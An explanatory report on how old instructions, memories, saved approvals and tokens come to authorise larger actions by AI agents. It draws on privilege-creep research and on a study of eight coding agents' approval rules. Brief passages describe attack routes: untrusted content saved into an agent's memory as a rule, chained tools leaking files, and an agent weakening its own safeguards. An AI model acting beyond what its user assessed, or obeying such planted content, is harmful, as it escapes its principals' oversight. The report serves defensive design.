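# How old instructions and permissions come to authorise larger actions by AI agents

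## Where an AI agent's standing authority comes from

An AI agent is a computer system in which an artificial intelligence model decides what steps a task needs and takes them. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can open files, run programs, send messages and fill in forms, and it keeps going until it finishes or needs something from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats.

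The article gives the example of a user who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and files the expenses claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may recognise that it does not know the cap and pause to ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the user agrees, Claude reads the policy and carries on.

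Four parts let an AI agent act. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the software around the model. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or the expenses system; without them, Claude could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files and networks the agent can reach. The same agent has access to different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone, and the stakes are different too.

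The policy article uses "harness" only for instructions and guardrails, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), written for developers, also includes the loop, the tools and the management of the text the model receives. The wider definition is more useful for questions of permission, because a model on its own only produces text. When that text is a request to use a tool, the harness checks the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

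The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. In the expenses example, the principal is the employee, and the employer is involved indirectly. A grant is any act by which a principal allows an agent to do something. It can be an instruction in ordinary language ("file these receipts") or a software setting that gives the agent access to the expenses system.

Many grants of authority lapse after one task, but others stay in force. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes episodic agents, which reset after each task, from always-on agents, which keep preferences, permissions, credentials and past lessons. A designer can assess an episodic agent's safety by looking at the current prompt and tool calls, but any of an always-on agent's stored records can also shape or authorise its next action. An agent counts as always-on if its records persist,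 even if it doesn't run continuously. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on such systems and found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving these records than to governing them.

Standing authority reaches an agent through written instructions, through stored memories and through permissions that software enforces.

### System prompts and instruction files

A system prompt is text that a developer or deploying business places before every conversation to direct the model. A shop might use one to tell its customer-service agent which refunds to approve. The shop's customers usually don't see it, and it applies to each new conversation until the developer changes it.

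Instruction files do a similar job for individuals and teams. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, loads files named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Anthropic advises users to put in them whatever they would otherwise have to explain again, including "always do X" rules. These are standing instructions because the writer means them to apply to future tasks as well as the present one. A programmer can write a personal file, a team can share one alongside its code, and an organisation can install one on every machine. The agent can also draft a file or add a line when a user asks, and the text stays until someone edits it.

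Claude Code gives the contents of these files to the model as a message after the system prompt. The model interprets them, but nothing in the software makes it obey them. Anthropic calls them "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that if two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Likewise, a line that allows the agent to publish code may lead the agent to try, but it does not give the agent a login to the publishing service.

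### Stored memories

Claude Code also keeps notes that the model writes for its own later use. Anthropic calls this feature auto memory, and it is on by default in local sessions. The model selects what to record, which includes the user's role and working preferences, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing projects, and where to find outside information. At the start of each conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less. The model opens the more detailed notes when it needs them.

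These notes can outlive the conversations that produced them. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but memory files stay unchanged until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. If a user once remarked that small fixes need no review, a note to that effect may therefore remain after the record of the user's exact words and their context is gone. Claude Code records when notes in its standard format were written, so a later reader can see how old they are.

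An agent's memory can also change between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a scheduled process called "dreaming" that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns and revises the agent's memory. Developers can review the revisions or let them take effect automatically.

The model interprets a memory, as it does an instruction file, and no software enforces either. A memory can still influence consequential actions. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently set a tool call's default settings, and that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher.

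### Permissions that software enforces

Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce permission systems for coding agents to two questions: what can the agent access, and when must it ask for approval? Software can enforce both answers, regardless of what permissions the model infers it has.

The user answers the second question partly through saved approvals. Suppose Claude Code is about to run a program's tests. It shows the command and offers replies that include "Yes" and "Yes, and don't ask again". If the user picks the latter, the harness saves a rule in a settings file and runs matching commands without asking in future sessions anywhere in that project. Permission to modify files, by contrast, ends with the session. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, and that instructions in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file do not change what the rules allow. The harness checks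 first for a rule that forbids the action, then for one that requires the user's approval, and then for one that allows it.

ChatGPT has similar settings for the outside accounts that users connect. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and some personal users can choose "Always allow" while approving a single action. Changing the setting later does not revoke ChatGPT's existing access to the connected account, which depends on a separate access token.

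A token is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it may act on an account. An application gets one from Google by asking for "scopes", each of which names a kind of data and a level of access. The user sees the request on a consent screen and agrees once. From then on, Google's servers check the application's requests against those scopes, regardless of how the model interprets the user's wishes.

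*Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, a Google Groups thread, quotes Google's documentation on when a long-lived token may stop working. The user may revoke access, leave the token unused for six months, change the password on an account whose token covers Gmail, or exceed a limit on token requests. An agent that checks a mailbox daily will never meet the six-month condition. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, applications built on Apps Script, the company's scripting platform, also keep their tokens after a password change, even if the script reads mail.

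Organisations often give software its own identity, called a service account, instead of having it use an employee's. An administrator sets up the account and, in Google's business products, can authorise it to act as any user in the organisation. It can then open employees' mailboxes without each employee's consent. According to the forum thread, a token for such an account lasts at most 43,200 seconds (twelve hours), even where an administrator has allowed an extension. The software can request another token, however, so the standing authority lies in the account and lasts until an administrator removes it.

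### Competence, affordance and authority

An agent can become able to do more without anyone giving it a new permission. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three properties that people often group together as an agent's "abilities". Competence is what the agent can work out or plan. Affordance is what its tools let it attempt. Authority is what the surrounding system permits it to do on the user's behalf. Zhang and Zhang treat the agent as the model plus its harness, since a new memory or tool can change its conduct as much as a new model can.

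When a developer replaces the model and leaves everything else in place, only the agent's competence changes. Anthropic's policy article says of the company's latest release at the time that a single generation can meaningfully shift what agents can do. The new model can then carry out longer and more intricate plans with the same tools and token. Developers may have left some actions unguarded because the earlier model could not have managed them. *Agent Harness Design* says more generally that harnesses encode assumptions about what Claude cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as the model improves.

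ChatGPT is an example of an agent gaining affordances without needing a more capable model. *ChatGPT Gets Write Access to Google and Microsoft Productivity Apps* reports that on 18 March 2026 OpenAI added "write" actions to connections that until then could only read and summarise, which let ChatGPT edit documents, schedule meetings and send mail through Outlook. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes ChatGPT sending email from connected Gmail accounts.

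Whether an agent's authority grows with its tools depends on what the principal approved earlier. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that the outside provider's approval, the scopes and ChatGPT's own list of enabled actions are separate checks. For many apps, an administrator can also choose in advance whether to enable all actions that OpenAI introduces later, only those that read, or none. If the administrator chooses to enable them all, the agent can gain new actions without anyone considering each one.

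Finally, an agent's authority can change while its model and tools stay the same. OpenAI describes a case in which an organisation has enabled a Google action in ChatGPT, but the administrator of its Google Workspace (Google's suite for businesses) has not approved the permission scope the action needs. The agent can attempt the action but gets an error. Once the administrator approves the scope and the user reconnects the account, the same attempt succeeds.

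Together these three properties determine an agent's reach, the consequential actions it can actually carry out under a grant at a given time. A change in any one of them can widen reach, but only some of these changes resemble privilege creep, the gradual build-up of access rights that security engineers have long known. A task's requirements can also change while the agent stays the same. Zhang and Zhang, who aim to model formally when a grant should survive change, give the example of a coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it. The model, the harness and the list of tools stay the same, but the next action has consequences outside the user's machine.

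### "Keep my inbox tidy"

In an invented example, a user gives an email assistant one standing instruction: "Keep my inbox tidy." The assistant's only tool labels messages, for example as receipts or newsletters, so the worst it can do is mislabel them.

Even this assistant may hold more authority than it uses. If it works through Gmail's API, it needs permission to change the labels on a message. Google's reference page for that operation, *Method: users.messages.modify*, lists the required scope as gmail.modify or a broader one. Google describes gmail.modify as also covering reading, composing and sending mail, but not permanent deletion that bypasses the bin. The scope does allow a program to move mail to the bin, because Google lists TRASH among the labels that a program can apply. Only the design of the assistant's one tool restricts it to harmless labels.

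Two years later, the developer has replaced the model and added tools. The agent can now delete messages, unsubscribe from mailing lists, reply to people and close accounts with online shops. The user has not changed the instruction. The old token already lets the agent reply, move mail to the bin and unsubscribe from any list that accepts requests by email. Permanent deletion would need a broader scope, which the user would have to approve on a new consent screen. Closing a shop account happens on the shop's own website, where Google's scopes don't apply, though the agent can read any confirmation the shop emails to the user. The user may not be present when the agent does any of this. ChatGPT, for example, already offers tasks that start whenever new mail arrives in a connected Gmail account.

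Google's servers check each request against the token, but they don't receive the user's written instruction. Their check therefore can't settle whether "Keep my inbox tidy", written for an assistant that could only label emails, also covers deleting, unsubscribing, replying and closing accounts, or whether the agent should ask the user before relying on it.

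## Privilege creep: permissions that pile up

Privilege creep is the gradual build-up of access rights beyond what the holder's current work needs. The term comes from workplace computing, where the holder is usually an employee and the rights cover things like shared folders, customer databases and servers. An AI agent can build up permissions in a similar way as its user saves one approval after another. Employers have dealt with the problem for much longer, so the evidence on how it arises and how well people reverse it comes from workplaces.

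### How access accumulates

Suppose someone joins a company's customer-support team and gets access to the ticketing system. Two years later she moves to finance, and her new manager requests access to the invoicing system. She keeps the old access because she needs a few more weeks to close her tickets. Later an engineer makes her an administrator during an outage so she can restart a server, and one summer she gets access to payroll while covering for a colleague. After five years she still has all four sets of rights, though she needs only one.

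Each permission made sense when it was granted. According to TechTarget's IT reference entry *privilege creep*, job changes are a common cause because people may need their old rights during a handover, but employers rarely revoke them afterwards. Rapid7's *what is least privilege access* points out that temporary work has the same effect if nobody withdraws the access when the assignment ends. Security Magazine adds that organisations which handle role changes manually can easily forget to remove access from the previous role.

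An employee who needs access to a system to do her job asks for it, and her manager has every reason to agree. When she no longer needs it, keeping it doesn't interfere with her work, so she has no reason to mention it. Her permissions therefore increase with each new role or emergency, and decrease only if someone checks for ones she no longer needs.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on design principles for secure systems, described a similar asymmetry in software faults. Users soon notice a fault that wrongly refuses them access, but one that wrongly allows access may go unnoticed, because people doing their ordinary work don't try to open things they have no reason to use. The tutorial concluded that a system should deny access by default and allow it only for a positive reason. That default limits the granting of permissions,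 but it doesn't remove a permission once the reason for it has gone.

Removing access can also be harder than it looks. Groll (2025), a dissertation on access rules in organisations, gives the example of an employee who can close customer requests both because he works in customer support and because he administers the ticketing system. If he loses one role, he keeps the permission through the other. A permission that has gone unused for eleven months may also still be necessary, since an office worker may need to submit a balance sheet only once a year. Groll notes that without regular upkeep, sets of access rules commonly proliferate and their quality declines as the organisation changes.

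Software accounts have the same problem. Okta's *Privilege creep in NHIs and the principle of least privilege* describes "non-human identities" whose permissions spread over time across cloud services and data stores. The accounts keep working, but their access no longer matches their intended roles. Okta sells products for managing such accounts, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but the mechanism is plausible. When an employee changes jobs or resigns, someone has a reason to review her access, but there may be no such occasion to review a service account like the ones that let an agent open employees' mailboxes.

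### Least privilege

The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that each user or program should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle of least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. For example, a program without permission to delete files can't delete the wrong ones by mistake. The principle also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely. If someone does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the principle to the military's "need-to-know" rule, under which rank alone doesn't entitle a person to see a secret.

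Because the principle limits access to what a job requires, a grant can stop complying when the job changes, even if the grant stays the same. The support worker's access to the ticketing system was the least she needed while she answered tickets, but it became excessive once she finished her last one.

The principle also depends on which permissions are available. The email assistant told to "Keep my inbox tidy" got the narrowest scope on offer, which still allowed far more than labelling needed. That grant was excessive from the start, whereas in privilege creep the excess builds up over time. The two often occur together, since broad permissions pile up faster than narrow ones.

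Saltzer and Schroeder also held that a system should check every access to every object, and they advised scepticism about "remembering the result of an authority check" to improve performance. If someone's authority changes, the system has to update every remembered result. A saved approval is one such result, although it saves the user's time more than the computer's. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so this one doesn't rule out saved approvals. But designers who use them should plan for changes in the circumstances in which the user gave approval.

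### Access reviews

Organisations try to reverse privilege creep with periodic access reviews. TechTarget explains that in these reviews, managers and the owners of computer systems check whether each employee still needs their roles and rights, and revoke any they don't. A department head might receive a list of the systems each team member can open and choose whether to keep or remove each entry.

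Many organisations must review access permissions. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) names several sets of rules behind the practice: the American laws SOX, on company accounts, and HIPAA, on health information; the Basel III standards for banks; and MaRisk, the German financial supervisor's requirements for managing risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers least privilege, in control AC-6 of its security controls catalogue, SP 800-53. Multiplier, which sells access-management software, argues in its guide *Access Reviews That Actually Work* that regular reviews determine whether least privilege takes effect or "stays as policy language".

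The available evidence suggests that reviewers approve almost every permission they check. In *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021) used the records of one quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company asked 855 reviewers to decide whether employees should keep particular permissions, which came to 71,464 decisions, or about 84 each. The reviewers kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided.

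Most permissions in a working company are probably correct, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. To find mistakes, Groll and colleagues built a statistical model of each reviewer from that person's past decisions. For each permission a reviewer had kept, they took a weighted vote of the other reviewers' models on whether to keep it, giving more weight to models with more data on similar cases. They applied this method to the 36,181 decisions about one large application, with a strict threshold to flag only the most suspicious approvals. It flagged 33, and experts at the partner companies confirmed 30 of them as errors. Because the threshold was strict, that figure is a poor guide to the total number of mistakes.

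In one of the confirmed cases, two employees had left the company during the previous month. Their manager knew this and marked their permissions for removal. Four of their other permissions went to a system administrator, whom nobody had told, and the administrator approved all four. In other cases, the experts thought that reviewers had pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists, each with at least five years' experience, what share of permissions in medium and large organisations was excessive. The average answer was 22.8%. Reviewers in the earlier study removed 1.2%, and Baumer and colleagues conclude from the difference that reviews fall well short. The comparison is suggestive, but it sets an estimate for organisations in general against a count from one company. That company held a review every quarter, so earlier rounds may already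 have removed some of the excess.

Baumer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they knew the right answers. They recruited 102 participants at a German university, most of them students of business informatics or IT security, and had each review the permissions of a fictitious marketing department. A one-page guide described what the department's three teams did. Of the 160 permissions, 80 were legitimate and 80 excessive, and the guide gave enough information to judge each one correctly. A third of the participants saw no preset answer. For another third, the software had already selected "accept" for every permission, and for the rest it had selected "reject".

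The participants with no preset answer kept 57.8% of the permissions, when the right figure was 50%. About a fifth of what they kept was excessive. Nearly everyone in the study improved the department's permissions, but they tended to keep access even though removing it would harm nobody and no colleague would complain. Baumer and colleagues suggest that status quo bias, the tendency to leave an existing arrangement alone, may explain this.

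This leaning is too small to explain approval rates like the one at the European company. Real reviewers also face pressures that the experiment removed. Baumer and colleagues point out that taking away a permission goes against a real person's interests. People quickly notice a mistaken removal, and the reviewer alone is to blame, but a mistaken approval isn't immediately visible, and everyone who approved the same permission in earlier rounds shares the responsibility.

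Reviewers are often short of time and information too. Permissions may have obscure names, and the person who knows what one is for may work in another department. Rules usually require a review only once a year, but some organisations hold one every quarter in case too few managers take part. Baumer and colleagues interviewed a specialist at an insurance company that had once made reviewers write a note about each permission. One reviewer entered question marks in every box. An opinion column in SecurityWeek likens the manager's task to checking the ticket stubs of a cinema audience during the film, and says many managers approve access for everyone.

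A preset answer of "reject" did change participants' decisions. They kept 51.8% of the permissions, close to the correct share, but they didn't become significantly better at telling which permissions were excessive, and they removed slightly more legitimate ones. Both kinds of preset answer saved time and reduced participants' reported mental effort. The experiment used a commercial review tool from Nexis, which employed two of the four researchers. The team still reported that the preset answers failed to improve accuracy, a finding unfavourable to the company.

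### Saved approvals in eight coding agents

Coding agents can accumulate permissions much faster than employees do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined how eight released agents store a user's approvals and decide which later actions those approvals cover. (They are a different team from Zhang and Zhang, who distinguished competence, affordance and authority.)

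In each agent's source code, the researchers found the code that records a user's decision and the code that checks that record before a later action. They traced which details of the original action carried over from the first to the second. They then tested their reading on the agent's own permission system. After saving an approval in the normal way, they changed one detail of the action at a time and noted whether the agent asked the user again. They also tried an action that nobody had approved, to make sure the agent hadn't stopped asking altogether.

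Of the eight agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode turn a user's "yes" into a reusable rule. Cline and Continue rely on general settings for what the agent may do. In OpenHands, an approval lasts only for the conversation, and Aider stores refusals. Whether approvals pile up therefore depends on how the developer designed the harness.

The four agents with reusable rules differ in how much of the approved action they keep. Suppose a user approves the command "python3 runner.py", where "python3" is the program that runs Python code and "runner.py" is the file to run. The table shows what each agent would keep, and the last column gives the share of later actions that would ordinarily need approval but run without it after 64 tasks.

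| Agent | What a later action has to match | What the agent keeps from "python3 runner.py" | Share running silently after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Name of the tool | The shell, the tool that runs commands | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI | Command root, meaning the program's name | python3 | 0.84 |
| Codex | Command prefix, meaning the opening words | python3 runner.py | 0.12 |
| OpenCode | Exact command | The whole command | 0.11 |

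With Goose, the user has in effect approved every shell command the agent could run, including ones unrelated to Python. With Gemini CLI, the user has approved any use of Python. In another Gemini CLI example, from Zhang and colleagues, a user approves "chmod 644 note.txt", which sets who may read or change one file. This creates a rule for chmod in general, so the agent can then change the permissions on other files without asking. The Codex rule in the table would cover "python3 runner.py" with extra options at the end, while OpenCode's would not.

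To measure how quickly these rules add up, Zhang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out by running commands. They built up each agent's saved approvals from a series of ordinary tasks and then looked at actions from other tasks, which had played no part in creating the approvals. Their measure, "conditional history exposure", is a conditional probability:

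exposure after h tasks = Pr(the action runs without asking after h tasks, given that it would need approval in a fresh state)

A fresh state is one with no approvals saved from earlier tasks. If 100 of the later actions would trigger a request for approval in a fresh state, and 44 of them run without a request after two tasks, the exposure is 0.44. The measure leaves out actions that never need approval, such as those an agent's default settings already allow. Including them would make every agent look more permissive than its saved approvals make it.

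Goose reached 1.00 after a single task and stayed there. Every later action that would once have prompted a question ran without one. This happened because Terminal-Bench tasks consist of commands run through the shell, and Goose's matching rule names only the shell. Once the user has approved it, there are no more permissions to accumulate.

Gemini CLI started at 0.12 after one task, rose to 0.44 after two and reached 0.84 after 64. Its rules name individual programs, and programming work uses the same few programs again and again, so each approval of a common program covers many later commands. Rare programs take longer to appear, which would explain why the increase slows.

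Codex and OpenCode rose steadily but only to 0.12 and 0.11 after 64 tasks, a level Gemini CLI had reached after one task. A rule that includes a specific filename is unlikely to match a command from an unrelated task, and an exact rule matches only if the agent repeats the command word for word.

The results for Codex and OpenCode are surprisingly close, given that a prefix covers more than an exact command. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure depends on how much later tasks overlap with earlier ones, as well as on how precise the matching rule is. If few commands in a new task begin in the same way as an old one, a prefix has little chance to cover more than an exact match would. The length of the prefix matters too. One Codex rule they reproduce contains only the word "python3", so it would match any Python command, as Gemini CLI's rule does.

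The exposures would therefore differ for other kinds of work. Terminal-Bench tasks are varied, whereas a programmer who stays on one project may run the same tests every day. Codex and OpenCode would probably run a larger share of that programmer's actions without asking, but many of these would be exact repeats of something the programmer had approved. The measure counts all actions that no longer prompt a question, including some that the user hoped to stop being asked about when saving the approval. A user who approved each action without saving the answer would accumulate no permissions but would be asked much more often.

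Exposure also doesn't show where a saved approval applies. OpenCode and Codex have almost the same exposure after 64 tasks, but OpenCode keeps approvals within a project, while Codex saves them to a single file that it checks in every project. If a user approves a command while working on a private experiment, Codex can later run it in an employer's code without asking.

Zhang and colleagues found that a Codex rule keeps the opening words of the command but not the task, the project or the reason for the approval. Multiplier similarly complains that when workplaces approve access by chat, the message shows who approved it but rarely whether the access should expire. Someone who later tidies the file of Codex rules would face the same problem as the department head with a list of obscure permission names. They couldn't tell from a line that allows "python3" whether anything still depends on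 it, and removing it might interrupt work that the user cares about. The research on access reviews suggests that many people would leave it in place.

Zhang and colleagues also found that accumulated approvals made several agents easier to attack, and that more precise matching reduced the danger but did not eliminate it.

### Where the comparison with privilege creep stops

Saved approvals closely fit the pattern of privilege creep. The user grants each one when the agent needs it to continue a task, and some agents keep it after the task ends. The set of permitted actions then grows over time, even if each approval was sensible when the user gave it. The remedies from workplace security also apply in principle: narrower permissions, permissions that expire with the task, and regular reviews.

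The support worker took five years to collect four sets of rights, and annual reviews would have offered several chances to catch them, but Goose's exposure reached its maximum after one task. Even a weekly review would come too late to slow that, so how the agent saves the first approval matters more than how often somebody checks the list afterwards.

A more basic difference is that privilege creep happens only when permissions are added, so an administrator can find it by comparing someone's current permissions with those from a year ago. That comparison can miss changes in what an agent is allowed to do, because some of its permissions can come to allow much more without any change to the list. For example, if somebody rewrites the file runner.py, OpenCode's exact rule for "python3 runner.py" stays the same. The agent can still run the command without asking, but the command now does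 something else.

The email assistant, with its unchanged instruction and token, has the same problem on a larger scale. A careful reviewer would approve its permission to modify mail because it still needs that permission. The reviewer would find nothing new on the list of permissions, even though the assistant can now do far more than label messages.

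## Permissions that reach further without being changed

Comparing the email assistant's reach before and after its upgrade is more useful than comparing its lists of permissions.

An action falls within an agent's reach if the grant permits it, the tools make it possible and the model can manage it. In set notation, where ∩ means the overlap of two sets:

reach = actions the grant permits ∩ actions the tools make possible ∩ actions the model can manage

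### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company gives an agent an account that permits 12 operations on its customer records, from looking up an address to closing a customer's account. The agent's tools expose 3 of the 12, and the model can carry out only 2 of those. A year later the developer upgrades both the tools and the model, but nobody edits the agent's account.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
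|---|---|---|
| Operations the account permits | 12 | 12 |
| Permitted operations the tools expose | 3 | 9 |
| Exposed operations the model can manage | 2 | 9 |
| Reach | 2 | 9 |

Testing the new model or the new tools alone would miss most of the change. With the new model and the old tools, the agent's reach would be 3 at most. With the new tools and the old model, it might stay at 2 if the old model couldn't manage any of the six added operations. Two teams could each test their own part, correctly report little or no effect, and together release an agent that can do far more than before.

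The upgrade had this effect only because the account permitted ten operations that the agent wasn't using. If the company had followed least privilege and permitted only the two the agent was using, its reach would have stayed at 2 after the upgrade.

Counting operations also understates the growth, because an agent can combine them. Zhang and Zhang give the example of one tool that reads files and another that sends data over the network. Each may look low-risk, but together they let an agent leak a file. Two operations make only 2 ordered pairs, while nine make 72. Most will be harmless, but a reviewer can't know which without considering them, and longer sequences are even more numerous.

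Nobody can calculate exactly what an agent could achieve by chaining its permitted actions, at least if it may run shell commands. Zhang and Zhang point out that this would require solving the halting problem, which means deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. No algorithm can do this in general. They propose an estimate that errs on the side of including too much, so a system will sometimes block a safe action.

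### Six classes of change

Zhang and Zhang offer a checklist of six classes of change that can make an old grant out of date. One event can belong to several classes. Their work is a formal model, so it doesn't measure how often these changes happen.

Some changes, such as a new model, new instructions or an updated harness, affect how the agent chooses its actions. The model changed during the Australian government's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* records that the assistant ran on a version of ChatGPT-3.5 until May 2024 and then on ChatGPT-4 Turbo, which accepted much longer inputs. The agency describes the switch as making the assistant more useful. An assistant that can take in more text can also do more with the documents its user is allowed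 to open, even if nobody has changed the user's access.

Changing an agent's tools can alter what a task requires as well as what the agent can do. In an example from Zhang and Zhang, a coding agent tests programs on the programmer's machine until someone replaces its testing tool with one that also reports to a remote service. The task is still to run the tests, but the agent can no longer do so without sending data over the network. The opposite can happen too, when a local tool replaces one that needed a connection. Comparing lists of tools won't reliably detect either change, since a tool can keep its name while the remote service behind it changes what it does.

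When an agent delegates part of its work to another agent, its access may pass to that agent too. Suppose a user authorises a coding agent to find out why a test fails, and the agent later creates a second agent to handle the release. If the second agent inherits the session's access, it may hold the credentials for publishing the software, even though the user has never assessed this second agent. Zhang and Zhang argue that permission to create an agent does not entitle the new agent to everything its creator can do, and that it should get only the access its part of the work needs.

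Content that an agent reads can also become an instruction it follows. A coding agent might save a tool's untrusted output as a rule for future work. A misleading web page that affects one answer does limited damage, but the same text in the agent's memory can influence every later action under the permission. The agent's model and tools may still look exactly as they did when the user approved them.

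The safeguards around an agent can also weaken. In an invented case, a user saves an approval for all Python programs because the agent works in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no network access. Months later, a colleague turns the sandbox off to install software and forgets to turn it back on. The saved approval now covers programs that can send the user's files anywhere.

Zhang and Zhang say that an agent's ordinary authority must never let it weaken its own safeguards, and that any such change should need approval from outside the agent. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has introduced a control of this kind. According to *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, an article from the American software consultancy Convective, administrators have been able since September 2026 to block certain operations by GitHub's coding agent or require human approval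 for them. Users' own settings cannot weaken those rules.

The remaining class is a change in the phase of the task, and it can leave the agent completely untouched.

### The same agent at a later stage

The clearest example is the coding agent that goes from testing a program to deploying it, or putting it into use. By Zhang and Zhang's reasoning, the agent stays the same but the task needs more authority, because the program can't be deployed without changing something on a remote system.

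A mistake during deployment does more harm than one during testing, even though the agent is no more likely to make one. Suppose one command in a hundred is wrong. If a wrong command during testing wastes five minutes of the programmer's time, the average loss is three seconds per command. If a wrong command during deployment takes an online shop down for five hours, the average is three minutes of downtime per command, sixty times as long. A programmer who let the agent run tests unsupervised has not, by doing so, accepted the risk of unsupervised deployment.

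An agent can move to a new phase of work, such as from testing to deployment, without gaining any new access. If it already had the deployment credentials and a tool that could use them, it could have deployed the program during testing, but it had no reason to until now. Software that checks for new models, tools or permissions would therefore miss the change.

Zhang and Zhang list similar steps outside programming, such as going from drafting a message to sending it, or from browsing to buying. Their model handles these steps by attaching a phase to each grant, but it assumes a fixed list of phases. An instruction like "Sort out the bug customers are complaining about" doesn't include a phase, so someone has to decide whether it covers deployment. The agent's software can't determine that by inspecting the agent.

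### Time of check and time of use

A permission check can be out of date by the time a program relies on it, a problem security engineers call "time of check to time of use". Suppose a program with access to the whole computer lets users write to files they own. It correctly finds that Alice owns notes.txt, then opens notes.txt and writes what she typed. If Alice replaces notes.txt with a link to the system's password file between those steps, the program will overwrite the password file, because the name it checked now leads to a different file.

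The usual remedy is to close the gap, for example by opening the file first and then checking the opened file. The saved approval for "python3 runner.py" has a similar weakness, because it still applies after someone rewrites runner.py.

Zhang and Zhang describe the problem of changing agents as similar to the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, except that the protected resource can stay the same while the agent or its setting changes. It is as if notes.txt stayed the same while someone replaced the program that writes to it.

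Closing the gap in the software doesn't solve this version of the problem. Google's servers already check the email assistant's token on every request, and checking more often would give the same result because neither the token nor the mailbox has changed. The user's decision has gone out of date, because it was about a different assistant two years earlier. Such a decision can stay in force for years, and ordinary upgrades can make it unsuitable without anyone exploiting a split-second opening.

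### Applications that gain an agent

Software updates are a common way for a new program to take over an old permission. Browsers usually install new versions of an extension automatically, and ask the user again only if the new version requires further permissions. If a user has allowed an extension to read every page they visit, the developer could, without asking for wider access, add an AI assistant that analyses those pages. The extension would then have more tools and greater competence under the same permission.

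An AI agent can inherit much older permissions from the business application it runs in. Convective describes teams that spend weeks deciding what a new agent may do, then install it inside an application that already has its own credentials. The agent runs as that application, so it can use whatever the application can use, regardless of what the team wrote down. Convective says a typical ten-year-old system has a service account that was created for one connection and now serves six, along with access for suppliers the company no longer uses.

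The original application could use those credentials only in the ways its programmers had coded. An agent can choose new ways to use them, which adds competence and often affordances while the authority stays the same. In Convective's account, the team considers the agent's permissions, but nobody asks whether the application's old credentials still make sense now that an agent can use them. Convective sells this sort of audit, and its article describes a pattern from its own work rather than a documented incident. The article shows how the problem arises but not how common it is.

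### Old file sharing and AI search

Microsoft 365 Copilot can answer an employee's question by searching the organisation's files. The UK government's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* explains that the tool adopts the user's permissions and retrieves only documents the user could normally open. Installing Copilot therefore gives nobody new permissions.

Employees may be able to open many files that they would never have found on their own. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* describes a site of sensitive personnel documents that someone has shared with "Everyone except external users". The mistake could go unnoticed when people had to navigate to the site themselves, but Copilot shows them a document as soon as they ask a question that matches its contents. Microsoft calls such oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot.

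The Australian trial gave Copilot to more than 7,600 government staff in the first half of 2024, according to Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial*. The Digital Transformation Agency found that some participants could open documents they should not have had permission to see, and that Copilot had brought up sensitive material that staff had not classified or stored properly. The reported findings include no count of these incidents, so they show that the problem occurred but not its scale.

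One agency's representative blamed poor information management and said it was "not a Copilot issue". That fairly describes the original mistake, since the files had the wrong settings before Copilot arrived. But the same mistake had worse consequences once Copilot made the files much easier to find.

Employees' reach grew mainly because their tools changed. They gained a search that covered everything they could open and answered ordinary questions. The model's ability to match a question to a document's meaning also helped. The employees' authority stayed the same. The government deliberately adopted Copilot, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) says it was chosen partly because staff could quickly start using it in familiar applications. But the agency attributes the exposures largely to organisations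 that had not properly checked the security of their stored information before adopting it. Approving the new assistant did not prompt anyone to review the old sharing settings one by one.

One agency labelled sensitive files with Janusseal, another company's product, and reported that the labels did not work with Copilot. Interviewees worried that staff might gain access to restricted information as a result. Microsoft replied that this was a labelling problem rather than a security problem, and that Copilot had a built-in safeguard against it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a permission, because a label that tells a person to be careful may not restrict software at all.

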